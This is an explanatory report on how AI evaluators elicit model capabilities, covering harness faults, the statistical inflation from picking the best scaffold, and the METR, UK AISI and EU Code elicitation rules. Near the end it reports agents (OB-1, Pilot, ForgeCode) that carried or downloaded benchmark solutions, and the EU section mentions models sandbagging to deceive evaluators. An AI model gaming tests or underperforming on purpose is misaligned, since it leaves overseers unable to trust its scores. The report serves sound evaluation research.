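Even a correctly identified fault in a test may not explain why a model failed. On SciCode, Kapoor and colleagues found a tool error in 98% of failed runs, but also in every successful one. On CORE-Bench, agents met obstacles in the environment about four times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, so the obstacles are a more plausible cause of failure.

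People still need to read some complete transcripts before writing scanner questions, and to label examples so they can check the scanner's answers. The examples should include runs that the scanner did not flag, or nobody will notice what it misses. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters for subjective judgements and validating the scanner again whenever the scanning model changes. Someone with technical knowledge may also have to judge whether the agent's approach could have worked.

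### An invented case

Suppose a new model repairs 16 of 40 faulty programs, while its predecessor repaired 22. The new model also fails five of the ten easiest tasks, and its predecessor failed only one. In one of those five, a shop's program charges the wrong delivery fee for orders over 20 kg. The transcript shows the following:

1. The model prints the whole 900-line file. The harness returns only the first 4,000 characters, about 100 lines, and doesn't mention that it has cut the rest.
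2. The model sees no function for heavy orders, so it writes one near the top of the file.
3. The tests fail because the original function, on line 610, overrides the new one.
4. The model prints the file again, sees the same first part and rewrites its function. It repeats this until it reaches the token limit.

A scanner correctly reports that the model kept editing a function without checking whether the program used it, then ran out of tokens. Because 15 of the 24 failed runs ended at the token limit, the evaluator concludes that the budget was too small. But with four times the budget, the model repairs only 17 programs. On the delivery task, it edits the function for longer, still without checking whether the program uses it.

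The new model also uses its tools differently from its predecessor, so its failures may not mean that it is bad at debugging. The older model read files 80 lines at a time, so it rarely reached the 4,000-character cap. The harness had cut at least one output in 18 of the new model's 24 failed runs, but in only 2 of its 16 successful ones.

The evaluator keeps the cap and adds a notice of how many characters are missing. The model now requests the rest of the file, finds line 610 and fixes the fee.

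| Harness | New model | Previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | 16 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Original, second run | 17 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Four times the token budget | 17 of 40 | not run |
| Notice when output is cut | 27 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

With the notice, the new model solved 11 more tasks than in the first run and the old model solved 1 more, a difference of 10 tasks, or 25 percentage points. The failure was spurious in METR's terms, because such a notice should help with any long output. Raising the cap would have been a tradeoff, since long outputs also fill the context.

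### What a repair can prove

If a repair raises the score by more than chance would explain, and doesn't do part of the task for the model, the old score was too low. The notice in the invented case meets the second condition because it gives no information about the bug, but a hint to look at line 610 would not meet it.

A failed repair doesn't prove the model can't do the task. The repair may have been the wrong one, or may have worked and exposed another problem. Kapoor and colleagues say that to find out, researchers would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correct the error and continue from there. The team lacked the resources to do this. This uncertainty is also a reason to rerun a spurious failure instead of counting it as a success, although METR allows either.

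Testing one change at a time can also miss faults that occur together. Suppose a harness hides half of a file and its grader rejects any answer that ends with a blank line. If both faults affect every run, fixing either one alone leaves the score at zero, and the evaluator may wrongly rule out both. Evaluators can instead try all the suspected fixes at once, then remove them one by one to see which matter.

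If the score stays low then, the evaluator can report which repairs failed and how much effort went into them. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance greatly, and suggests having another team try to improve it.

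## Re-tuning for each model without selecting lucky results

Refitting a harness to a new model usually means trying several prompts, tools and scaffolds. Each version gives a slightly different score, partly by chance, so an evaluator who reports only the highest score will tend to overstate what the model can do. If the evaluator tested the old model with only one version of the harness, some of the new model's apparent improvement will be due to chance.

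### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a model would do equally well in each of J scaffolds, so that its true score μ is the same in all of them. The score measured in scaffold j is

X(j) = μ + s × [√r × Z(0) + √(1 − r) × Z(j)]

Here s is the standard error of a single score, r is the correlation between the scores, and the Zs are independent standard normal variables. Z(0) is luck that all the scaffolds share, for instance because the test happens to contain many easy tasks. Z(j) is luck that affects only scaffold j, such as a good guess in one run. Shared luck moves every score equally, so the scaffold with the highest score is simply the one with the largest Z(j). As Z(0) averages zero, this leaves

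average excess of the best score = s × √(1 − r) × E[largest of J standard normals]

With 100 tasks and a true score of 50%, s is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. For ten scaffolds the last factor is 1.54, so the best score is too high by an average of 7.7 points if r = 0 and 4.9 points if r = 0.6.

| Equally good scaffolds | Expected largest standard normal | Excess if r = 0 | Excess if r = 0.6 |
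|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 points | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points | 7.9 points |

Most of the damage comes from the first few scaffolds. Using four times as many tasks halves the excess.

The formula describes a bad case, because real harnesses differ in quality and a much better one will usually score highest. When Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in five harnesses on 63 tasks, each score had a standard error of about 6 points. If the harnesses were equally good, the gap between the best and worst scores would average at most about 14 points. The actual gap was 27 points, so the harnesses almost certainly differed in quality.

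Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in loops that repeatedly generate candidates and keep the high scorers. After 19 generations, the measured improvement was too high by an average of 10.8 points when the loops selected candidates on 16 test items, 6.1 points with 64 items and 1.8 points with 256. This is roughly the halving that the formula predicts for each fourfold increase in test items.

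The same study removed most of the average bias without extra runs by shrinking each winner's measured advantage by an estimate of how much of it was noise. With 16 items, however, the errors in the corrected gains still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a correction for benchmarks that evaluators use adaptively, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests one for leaderboards. In the latter's simulations, the correction reduced score inflation, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

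### Choosing on one set of tasks and reporting on another

The more reliable remedy is to choose the scaffold on a development set and report its score on a separate test set. In the example with ten equally good scaffolds and r = 0, the winner averages 57.7% on 100 development tasks. Its luck on those tasks doesn't carry over to 100 new ones, so it averages 50% on the test set, which is its true score. If the scaffolds do differ, the development set tends to pick a good one, and the test score rises only by the chosen scaffold's real advantage.

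Choosing a scaffold on the development set and scoring it on a separate test set works only once. Suppose the test score is 47%, and the disappointed evaluator returns to the development set, picks another scaffold and tests again. An evaluator who does this four times and reports the best test score is using the test set as a second development set. The reported score will be about 5 points too high on average, assuming the scaffolds are equally good and the chance errors in their scores are independent.

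People can select lucky results without intending to. On a public benchmark, hundreds of people may see test scores, copy the leading scaffold and adjust it, so the test set influences which scaffold they choose even if each of them submits only one result.

*MemoHarness* (2026), a study of automatically improved harnesses, shows that following the rule can mean reporting lower scores. During the search, one harness version reached 100% on the held-out tasks of a coding benchmark, and another reached 83.3% on those of Terminal-Bench. The final versions scored lower on these tasks because the researchers chose them by their results on separate validation tasks instead of picking the versions with the highest held-out scores.

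### METR's procedure and the judgement it requires

METR's 2024 guidelines build the two sets into a fixed order of work:

1. Give the model basic elicitation, including the best available scaffold and training in following instructions and using tools. If there are several versions, use the one that performs best.
2. Run the model on the development set and find the main causes of failure. Fix the spurious failures and try to fix the real ones.
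3. Repeat this until no spurious failures remain and the evaluators have addressed every major type of failure. They may also stop after addressing the five most important types if new types keep appearing.
4. Run the test set. If spurious failures appear there, fix them and rerun the task, patch the run and continue, or count it as a success.
5. Leave real failures on the test set as failures.

The different treatment in the last two steps makes sense statistically. The fix for a spurious failure isn't specific to the test tasks, so an evaluator who makes it after seeing those tasks fits the scaffold to them very little. But a new planning method devised to rescue three failed test tasks might work only on those three.

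The score then depends heavily on which failures the evaluators call spurious. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 test tasks, and an evaluator wrongly decides that ten of the failures were spurious. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each of those ten, rerunning them adds three points on average by luck, and counting them as successes adds ten. Rerunning a few successes as well would show how often results change by chance.

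METR's rules also guard more against scores that are too low than against scores that are too high. Evaluators may not lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat, and METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. If a success looks spurious, evaluators should alter and rerun the task only if it has a clear bug or new human attempts show it is much easier than they thought. METR worries that a developer might dismiss inconvenient successes to make its model look safe. These rules are reasonable in a test for dangerous abilities, but in a comparison between two models, the one with more borderline failures would gain more from them.

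METR has two checks on this discretion. Evaluators must describe why each imperfect test run failed, and an outside reviewer can read the transcripts to see whether only real failures remained. Evaluators should also compare scores on the development and test sets. A much higher development score suggests that the scaffold fits the development tasks too closely. METR then recommends trying a less heavily tuned version on the test set, in case the tuning hurts performance there.

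### The UK protocol and later guidance

UK AISI standardised its own experiments in 2025. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist with three aims. For scientific rigour, researchers set a baseline, decide what type of analysis they will do and run a pilot study. They must also avoid data leakage and account for differences between the tasks they tune on and those they test on. To share knowledge, they report results in a consistent format, including failed attempts. For good craftsmanship, they write prompts, build scaffolds, provide suitable tools, repair "egregious failures" and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help.

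Trying every technique increases J, which makes it more important to keep tuning tasks separate from test tasks. The record of failed attempts also helps, because a reader who knows that a reported scaffold was the best of 30 can estimate how much of its score might be luck. Readers can't estimate this when researchers publish only the best scaffold.

AISI also suggests matching the elicitation to the people who might misuse a model, since they differ in skill, expertise and computing power. Evaluators can use this to justify how much elicitation they do. A test of what an amateur could achieve might allow a few days of prompting, while a test for a well-funded group might need a team and thousands of runs.

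More detailed guidance followed in July 2026 from an international network of government bodies, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) divides a benchmark into three separate sets, an idea it credits to the UK protocol:

- **Exploratory set:** two to five items for trying things out by hand.
- **Tuning set:** usually 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
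- **Evaluation set:** usually 20–30%, which evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning.

NAAIMES calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why they chose the final one. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve their experiment plans, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. It leaves problems specific to agents to other guides but says many of its practices also apply to agents.

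On a small benchmark, the recommended split makes the score less precise. With 25 of 100 items left for evaluation, a score near 50% has a standard error of 10 points, which is more than the 7.7-point bias that the split removes. Unlike the bias, which always raises the score and isn't visible in the results, this error can go in either direction and is reflected in the confidence interval. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more, so a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

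One of its other checks is meant to detect a faulty copy of a model by comparing evaluators' results on the exploratory set with published scores. With five items, the score can change only in steps of 20 points, so the check will reveal a model that hardly works but not one that has lost a tenth of its ability.

### Looking for errors only when a score disappoints

Even without trying several scaffolds, evaluators can bias a comparison by looking for faults only when a score disappoints them. If a new model scores lower than they expected, they read transcripts, find a broken tool and repair it. They don't make the same checks when the model scores as well as they hoped, so any faults in that test still affect the published result.

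Here is an invented example in which the same harness fault costs each of two models 8 points.

| Treatment of the fault | Old model | New model | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator fixes it for neither | 61% | 58% | −3 points |
| Evaluator fixes it only for the new model | 61% | 66% | +5 points |
| Evaluator fixes it for both | 69% | 66% | −3 points |

The evaluator had expected about 60% from the old model and 65% from the new one, so only the new model's score prompted a search for faults. Every repair was correct, and the new model's 66% is more accurate than its first score. The comparison is still wrong because the fault that the evaluator fixed for the new model still affects the old model's score.

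Faults that raise scores also tend to go unfixed, because people rarely investigate why a model did well. For example, a grader that accepts wrong answers may stay in use for years.

Chance alone can produce a similar bias. If a model's true score is 50% and each independent run has a standard error of 5 points, an evaluator who reruns the test until the score is at least 50% will report 54% on average. The evaluator can easily blame a disappointing first run on a temporary server problem, and sometimes that will be the correct explanation.

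CORE-Bench had a version of this problem, since its developers corrected the grading by hand only for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, then scored 19 agents on the same repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958). If they had repaired the tasks for only one agent, that agent could have moved well up the ranking.

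### Equal effort, stopping rules and replication

The simplest remedy is to spend equal effort on each model. If the old and new models each run in ten equally good scaffolds on the same number of tasks, and their scores have similar standard errors and correlations, taking the best score inflates both by the same amount. Both scores are still too high, but the difference between them is unaffected. If only the new model gets ten attempts, its improvement on the 100-task test is overstated by up to 7.7 points.

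Equal tuning effort is hard to define. A week of work on the new model builds on everything the evaluators learned from the old one. They may also have spent months adjusting the harness to the old model without recording it. The number of scaffolds or runs is easier to check than the number of hours, but ten careless variations on one prompt would count the same as ten different designs.

A written stopping rule prevents evaluators from continuing until they like the result. METR's rule about the five main types of failure is one example. *HERO* (2026), a study of program-writing methods, reran an automated harness search under another such rule. The search stopped after a fixed number of runs, and the researchers kept the initial harness if no candidate did better. The weakness of any such rule is that new models break things in unforeseen ways. An evaluator who stuck to a preregistered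 plan after an API change had disabled the file editor would publish a useless score. The plan should therefore allow evaluators to fix plain bugs, provided they log each fix and rerun every model that the bug could have affected.

Rerunning the old model with the new method is the most direct remedy for unequal debugging, because each repair then applies to both models. It also supplies two of the four runs needed to show that a method has aged. In a related step in METR's guidelines, evaluators apply their whole procedure to a reference model such as GPT-4 and check that the score is about what they expect. But rerunning costs money and is possible only while the old model is available. It also doesn't correct for choosing the method by its results on the new model, since that method may suit the old model badly.

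Outside replication can reveal what the original team missed, as Nicholas Carlini's rerun of Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench did. But if 20 teams try to improve on a published score and only the most successful one announces its result, that result has again been selected partly for luck. A replication is most informative when the team commits beforehand to publishing whatever it finds and uses tasks that neither team has tuned on.

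Most evaluators will probably gain the most for their effort by keeping an untouched test set and rerunning the previous model. The test set removes the inflation in each score, and the rerun lets both models benefit from the same repairs. Stopping rules matter most for evaluators with no tasks to spare for a separate test set.

### Automated scaffold search

Language models can now do much of the tuning. In an automated search, one model, the optimiser, reads the transcripts of another model's attempts, rewrites that model's scaffold and runs it again. The model doing the tasks stays the same throughout.

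Hao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the optimiser in ReCreate, with GPT-5 mini doing the tasks. The optimiser could change the scaffold's instructions, workflow, tools and memory. It worked from about 20 development tasks in each area, and the researchers kept the remaining 38 to 417 for testing. A scaffold can overfit by adapting to details of the development tasks that don't recur elsewhere. To limit this, the optimiser collected suggestions from individual tasks and merged them into general rules. Without the merging step, scores in three areas fell by about 2 to 3 points.

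Across 13 test sets, the new scaffolds averaged 66.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best competing method. The gain varied a lot. On questions about NumPy, a Python library, the new scaffolds beat the best competitor by 6 points. On two software projects, the percentages correspond to only two more solved issues out of 211 and one more out of 55. The hand-designed competitors were also general prompting methods, not mature coding agents.

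When GPT-5 mini optimised its own scaffolds, they failed to beat the hand-designed ones in most areas. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowledge that Opus 4.5 wrote into the instructions. This is a problem for testing the newest models, because there may be no stronger model to write their scaffolds. It also makes the score harder to interpret, since a score achieved with a stronger model's advice reflects more than the weaker model's own ability.

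Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave the optimiser more freedom. It looks for the harness H that maximises a fixed model's average reward over a type of task:

H* = the harness H with the highest E[reward of the model in H]

The optimiser is Claude Code running Opus 4.6. It can read the code, scores and full transcripts of every earlier harness, and it can rewrite the whole harness. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in a few hours. The transcripts seem essential. On a text-classification problem, the median harness scored 50.0% when the optimiser could read them and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores.

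The chosen harness then scored 48.6% on separate test questions, 7.7 points more than the best earlier method. The best candidate had scored 56.7% on the questions used for the search. That 8-point drop is about what one would expect from selection, though the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. On nine other datasets not used in the search, the harness averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for the best earlier method, so part of the improvement clearly carried over to new data.

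In a second experiment, the search produced a method for looking up similar solved problems in olympiad mathematics. On 200 new problems, the method raised five models' scores by an average of 4.7 points compared with no look-up. Its advantage over a standard look-up method was only 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, but the search had used one of them, so only the other four provide evidence of transfer to new models.

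In the third experiment, the researchers used the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks to search for a harness and to report its score. Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the resulting harness, while the strong hand-built agent the search started from scored 74.7%. The difference is about one and a half tasks, which selection among dozens of candidates could easily produce. The researchers argue that others tune on this benchmark too, and that it is too small and expensive to split. They also checked the harness for text copied from particular tasks, which would catch a stored answer but not a general-looking rule that was kept because it happened to suit these 89 tasks.

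*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the winner and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the winning harnesses scored 1.2 points higher than the initial harness with Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4 and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini. The same kind of search had produced clear gains on the tasks used for tuning. These results fit overfitting well, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a real improvement of several points, and choosing a winner on only 10 tasks is close to random.

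*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) offers a way to take such gains apart:

gain on the search tasks = overfitting + effect of extra computation + remainder

The middle term is the gain from harnesses that make the model try more often or for longer. The remainder is the most that a generally better design could have contributed. The first two terms explained a large share of the gains in 21 combinations of model, task and search method where the gains were statistically significant. Extra computation can still be legitimate elicitation if the budget allows it, but an evaluator should give the old harness the same amount before concluding that the new design is better.

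How far a gain carries over seems to depend on how similar the new tasks are to the original ones. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 spent four rounds improving the harness of another model, LongCat-2.0, on three system-optimisation tasks. The gain was largest on those three and carried over to other system-optimisation tasks and to another model, but there was no clear gain on unrelated types of task. *TransHarness* (2026) found that changes which help on the original tasks can hurt on a new benchmark. Task similarity probably also explains why the search by Lee and colleagues generalised well in text classification, where the questions resemble each other, while the split Terminal-Bench test, where the tasks are very mixed, showed no such generalisation.

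The obvious way to avoid selecting lucky results is to use a broader development set. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so that a change has to work for all of them at once. It measures the effect only on held-out tasks and five further benchmarks.

Automated search makes it easy to specify equal effort when comparing two generations of models, since both can get the same optimiser, the same development tasks and the same number of candidates. It also makes 60 attempts as easy as one, so a score reported from the search tasks is more likely to be a lucky result than it was when engineers wrote each scaffold by hand.

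### Scaffolds that carried the answers

The most extreme form of tuning to a test is to build its solutions into the scaffold. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* lists several cases, including an agent called OB-1 whose program file contained encrypted solutions. Another agent, Pilot, copied each task's test folder into its workspace during set-up. Pilot's makers say this was an accident. The organisers removed both agents from the leaderboard.

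In the third case, ForgeCode had the highest score of any agent using Opus 4.6, 81.8%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce this score from the public code and suspected that it depended on unpublished components. Terminal-Bench's organisers found that ForgeCode starts each task by writing a notes file, and that in multiple instances it had downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. They changed the scores for those attempts to zero. It is unclear whether the downloads explain why the score could not be reproduced, but an evaluator who had taken 81.8% as the best achievable score would have overestimated the elicitation gap of every other harness.

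Under Terminal-Bench's rules, any task-specific information from the submitter counts as cheating. General advice doesn't, even if an engineer wrote it after reading about agents' failures on the benchmark, as with CORE-Agent's instructions for handling PDFs. Such advice can still inflate a score. For example, researchers developed a harness on three of ARC-AGI-3's public games, and it inflated Opus 4.6's score in one game.

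Terminal-Bench's new rules require a complete transcript of every successful attempt, and a language model checks them all for solutions found online. Usually, only the failures are read. The transcripts show what an agent downloads during a run, but they may not show what the developer hid in the program beforehand. New tasks that no developer has seen would expose both kinds of solution.

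## Fixed or tuned methods: which score to publish, and what the rules require

Evaluators who have avoided selecting lucky results still have to decide whether to publish the score from one unchanged harness, the score from the best harness they found, or both. The right choice depends on what readers want to know.

### Three questions about a model

| Question | Elicitation that answers it |
|---|---|
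| Which model does better under the same conditions? | One harness, with the same prompts, tools and limits for every model |
| How well does a model do as deployed? | The product or API settings that its customers normally use |
| What could a capable user get out of the model? | The best harness that evaluators can find within a stated budget of time, money and skill |

Safety thresholds depend on what a capable user could get a model to do. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model scores 45% in an old harness and 65% in a better one. The model has reached the threshold, because an attacker doesn't have to use the old harness and thousands of people can look for improvements after the release.

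A fixed harness is still useful as a first test. If the model scores 70% in it, and the successes are genuine, the evaluator can conclude without tuning that the model is over the threshold. Only a low score calls for more work. The developer could also act at a lower score, say 45%, to allow for an elicitation gap of 15 points. But a change of scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points, so a 15-point margin won't always be enough.

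### The case for a fixed method

When every model runs in the same harness, differences in score can't come from evaluators working harder on one model than on another. A fixed method also takes little work to apply. For each new model, ARC Prize writes a configuration with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, then runs the same code as before. Evaluators also make fewer decisions, so they have fewer chances to favour a model. ARC Prize tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of optimisation based on its results.

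However, identical settings are not neutral. People usually choose the prompts, tools and limits while testing a particular model, and those choices tend to favour models that resemble it. In PaperBench, changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, although both models ran under the same conditions each time.

The format of the questions can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a test of troubleshooting in virology labs. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling, though the two versions also had slightly different questions.

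It is also unclear whether "the same conditions" should mean equal time, equal tokens or equal spending, which can produce three different comparisons. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives simulated results of 72.6% for Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. If an evaluator stopped both models after 40 minutes, Astra's lead would probably be larger.

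Evaluators can reduce these problems by choosing several harnesses in advance and running every model in all of them. If one model leads in each, its lead doesn't depend on a single design. This costs several times as much as using one harness, and all the harnesses may still have been designed for older models.

### The case for tuning

Serious users adapt their prompts and tools to a model, so a tuned score is often closer to what they will get. Tuning also reduces the risk of false reassurance, which matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. Underestimating a model's hacking ability may leave it without safeguards, which is worse than disappointing its developer with a coding score that is too low.

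The main weakness of tuned scores is that differences between them partly reflect who did the tuning. Suppose two equally capable models each score 50% in a basic harness and could reach 65% after a month of tuning. A team that spends a month on one and a week on the other might report 65% and 55%. Equal budgets would help, but small companies can't afford as much tuning as large ones.

Tuning can also give false reassurance. A model that scores low after a month of tuning may still be capable of more than its score shows, and the effort may make evaluators too confident in that score.

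Fixed scores from several harnesses are better evidence for ranking models, but deciding whether a model is below a safety threshold requires a tuned score. Evaluators who have already done the tuning can usually add a fixed score with little extra work, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the result depends on elicitation.

### What developers know and outside evaluators don't

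A developer knows which tools, prompts and reasoning settings it used in training, while an outside evaluator has to ask or find out by trial and error. OpenAI, for example, knew that it had trained its models with their earlier reasoning retained, so it could tell why ARC-AGI-3's official harness suited them badly. Developers may also change the model and its software together. OpenAI updated its Codex harness when it released Astra, so an evaluator using the previous version would have tested Astra with a harness that OpenAI had already replaced.

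But developers also have more reason to tune selectively. A company wants high scores on benchmarks that attract customers, and may prefer low scores on tests for dangerous abilities. It could use its best harness on the benchmarks and a plain one on the safety tests, and still report both results truthfully. One way to check is to run the safety test's harness on a public benchmark. If the model scores far below the company's advertised result, the safety test probably used weak elicitation. A score close to the advertised one is weaker evidence that the elicitation was good, because a harness that works well for coding may work poorly for biology.

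Outside evaluators have less to gain from a particular result, but they often have too little time, as METR did with o1-preview.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". These companies can use the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply.

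Appendix 3.2 of the chapter sets out the requirements for elicitation. Signatories must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives the evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix gives several examples: adapting the computing power available during the test, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, and doing fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, the elicitation must match:

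- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario;
- the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools, based on the products that the company plans or considers and on known uses of similar models.

These rules cover deployment and capable users but don't require the same harness for every model. Because the state of the art changes, a method that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor. The appendix doesn't define the term further or set a number of attempts, so companies and regulators may disagree about what is sufficient.

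The chapter also requires companies to include a safety margin for possible under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must give internal and external evaluators adequate model access, information, computing power and engineering support, including help fixing bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is far longer than METR had with o1-preview.

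Companies must also describe their elicitation in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must compare scores across model versions and test settings, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples have an 83% chance of including an affected run if a harness fault affects 30% of runs, but a 14% chance if it affects 3%.

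An outdated method could cause particular trouble in the lighter tests that companies may run during development, which don't have to meet the requirements of Appendix 3. If weak elicitation keeps those scores low, a company may not notice that it should start a fuller assessment sooner.

The other place is a rule that lets a company skip independent external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also foresee no materially different risk and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A harness that suits only the earlier model could make a more capable successor appear to meet the benchmark condition. The chapter guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations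 here too, and a wide safety margin for measurement errors. But a company that doesn't know its harness is outdated could still wrongly conclude that the new model meets the condition.

### Who has to follow the Code, and since when

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they must show that they comply in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the Code, and they may receive more requests for information and model access.

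The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Enforcement was to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From that date, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

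### The STREAM reporting standard

The public needs different rules, because a report to the AI Office may not show outside readers how a company obtained its scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for publishing the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. Three of its 28 criteria are about elicitation.

| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
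|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and which safeguards each had | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their abilities differ from the released model's |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether evaluators tried to get round them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the results |
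| Elicitation methods | Prompting, sampling, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | Much more detail, including how evaluators designed the prompts, the fine-tuning data, sampling settings and resource limits |

Under separate criteria, developers have to report uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under major alternative conditions, or state that they tried no alternatives. They can withhold sensitive details if an independent body sees them and vouches for the work.

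McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself. A developer could meet it by fully describing an outdated harness. The criteria also don't explicitly require developers to report the total effort they spent on elicitation or how many harnesses they discarded, although the sample text includes staff numbers and weeks of work.

In one of the standard's invented examples, a model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has more resources and evaluators take the best of five answers. In another invented example, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities. If both examples concerned the same test, only the 63.7% score would lead to further testing.

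Scoring a model on the best of five answers can overstate what a user would get. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, at least one of five independent answers will be correct 67% of the time. The 67% figure is a fair estimate of what a user could get if the user can recognise the correct answer. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but an amateur may not know which of five laboratory protocols is right. The sample text also describes giving the model up to three more attempts on questions where it scored low. These retries can only raise the score, so they would distort a comparison with a model that had none.

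### What system cards disclose

Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports included some useful details, but none fully met the criterion for elicitation methods. The researchers suggest that companies may omit details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. They chose reports among the most detailed at the time, so other reports were probably worse.

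Later in 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared eight developers' reporting with Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code. It found measures including flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

In 2026, corrections to two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, showed how much a single setting can matter to readers. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave the budget for one test as a million tokens. Six days later, Anthropic corrected this to unlimited. Readers who saw the original figure might have blamed the token limit for some of the failures.

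The correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concerned Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business. Fable 5 did best at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum, so Anthropic had tried more than one setting. This matters because the best of several scores is more likely to be lucky than a score from a single setting.

The OpenAI *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses how OpenAI treats refusals. According to a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI counts them as successes to get a cautious upper bound. The commentary argues that this scoring probably explains the few large gains on Astra's biology tests.

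For example, suppose refusals count as successes. An older model that solves 50 of 100 tasks and refuses 5 scores 55%, while a newer one that also solves 50 but refuses 20 scores 70%. Counting refusals this way is reasonable when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but it can make a more cautious model look more capable. If developers also published the number of refusals, readers could calculate the score with and without them.

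Which version of the model is tested also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1's scores better reflect what the general public will get, while Mythos 5.1's are closer to what someone could do after getting past Fable's safeguards.

These disclosures cover token budgets, reasoning effort, refusals and safeguards. To judge the elicitation gap, a reader would need all of them for the same score, along with the scaffold, the staff time, the number of attempts and the alternatives evaluators rejected.

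### A model disclosure

This disclosure concerns an invented model, Larch 3, and its predecessor, Larch 2. Before the test, the developer had agreed to add safeguards if a model could solve 60% of the tasks.

| | Fixed method | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| Larch 2 (95% range) | 41% (34–48%) | 45% (38–52%) |
| Larch 3 (95% range) | 48% (41–55%) | 63% (56–70%) |
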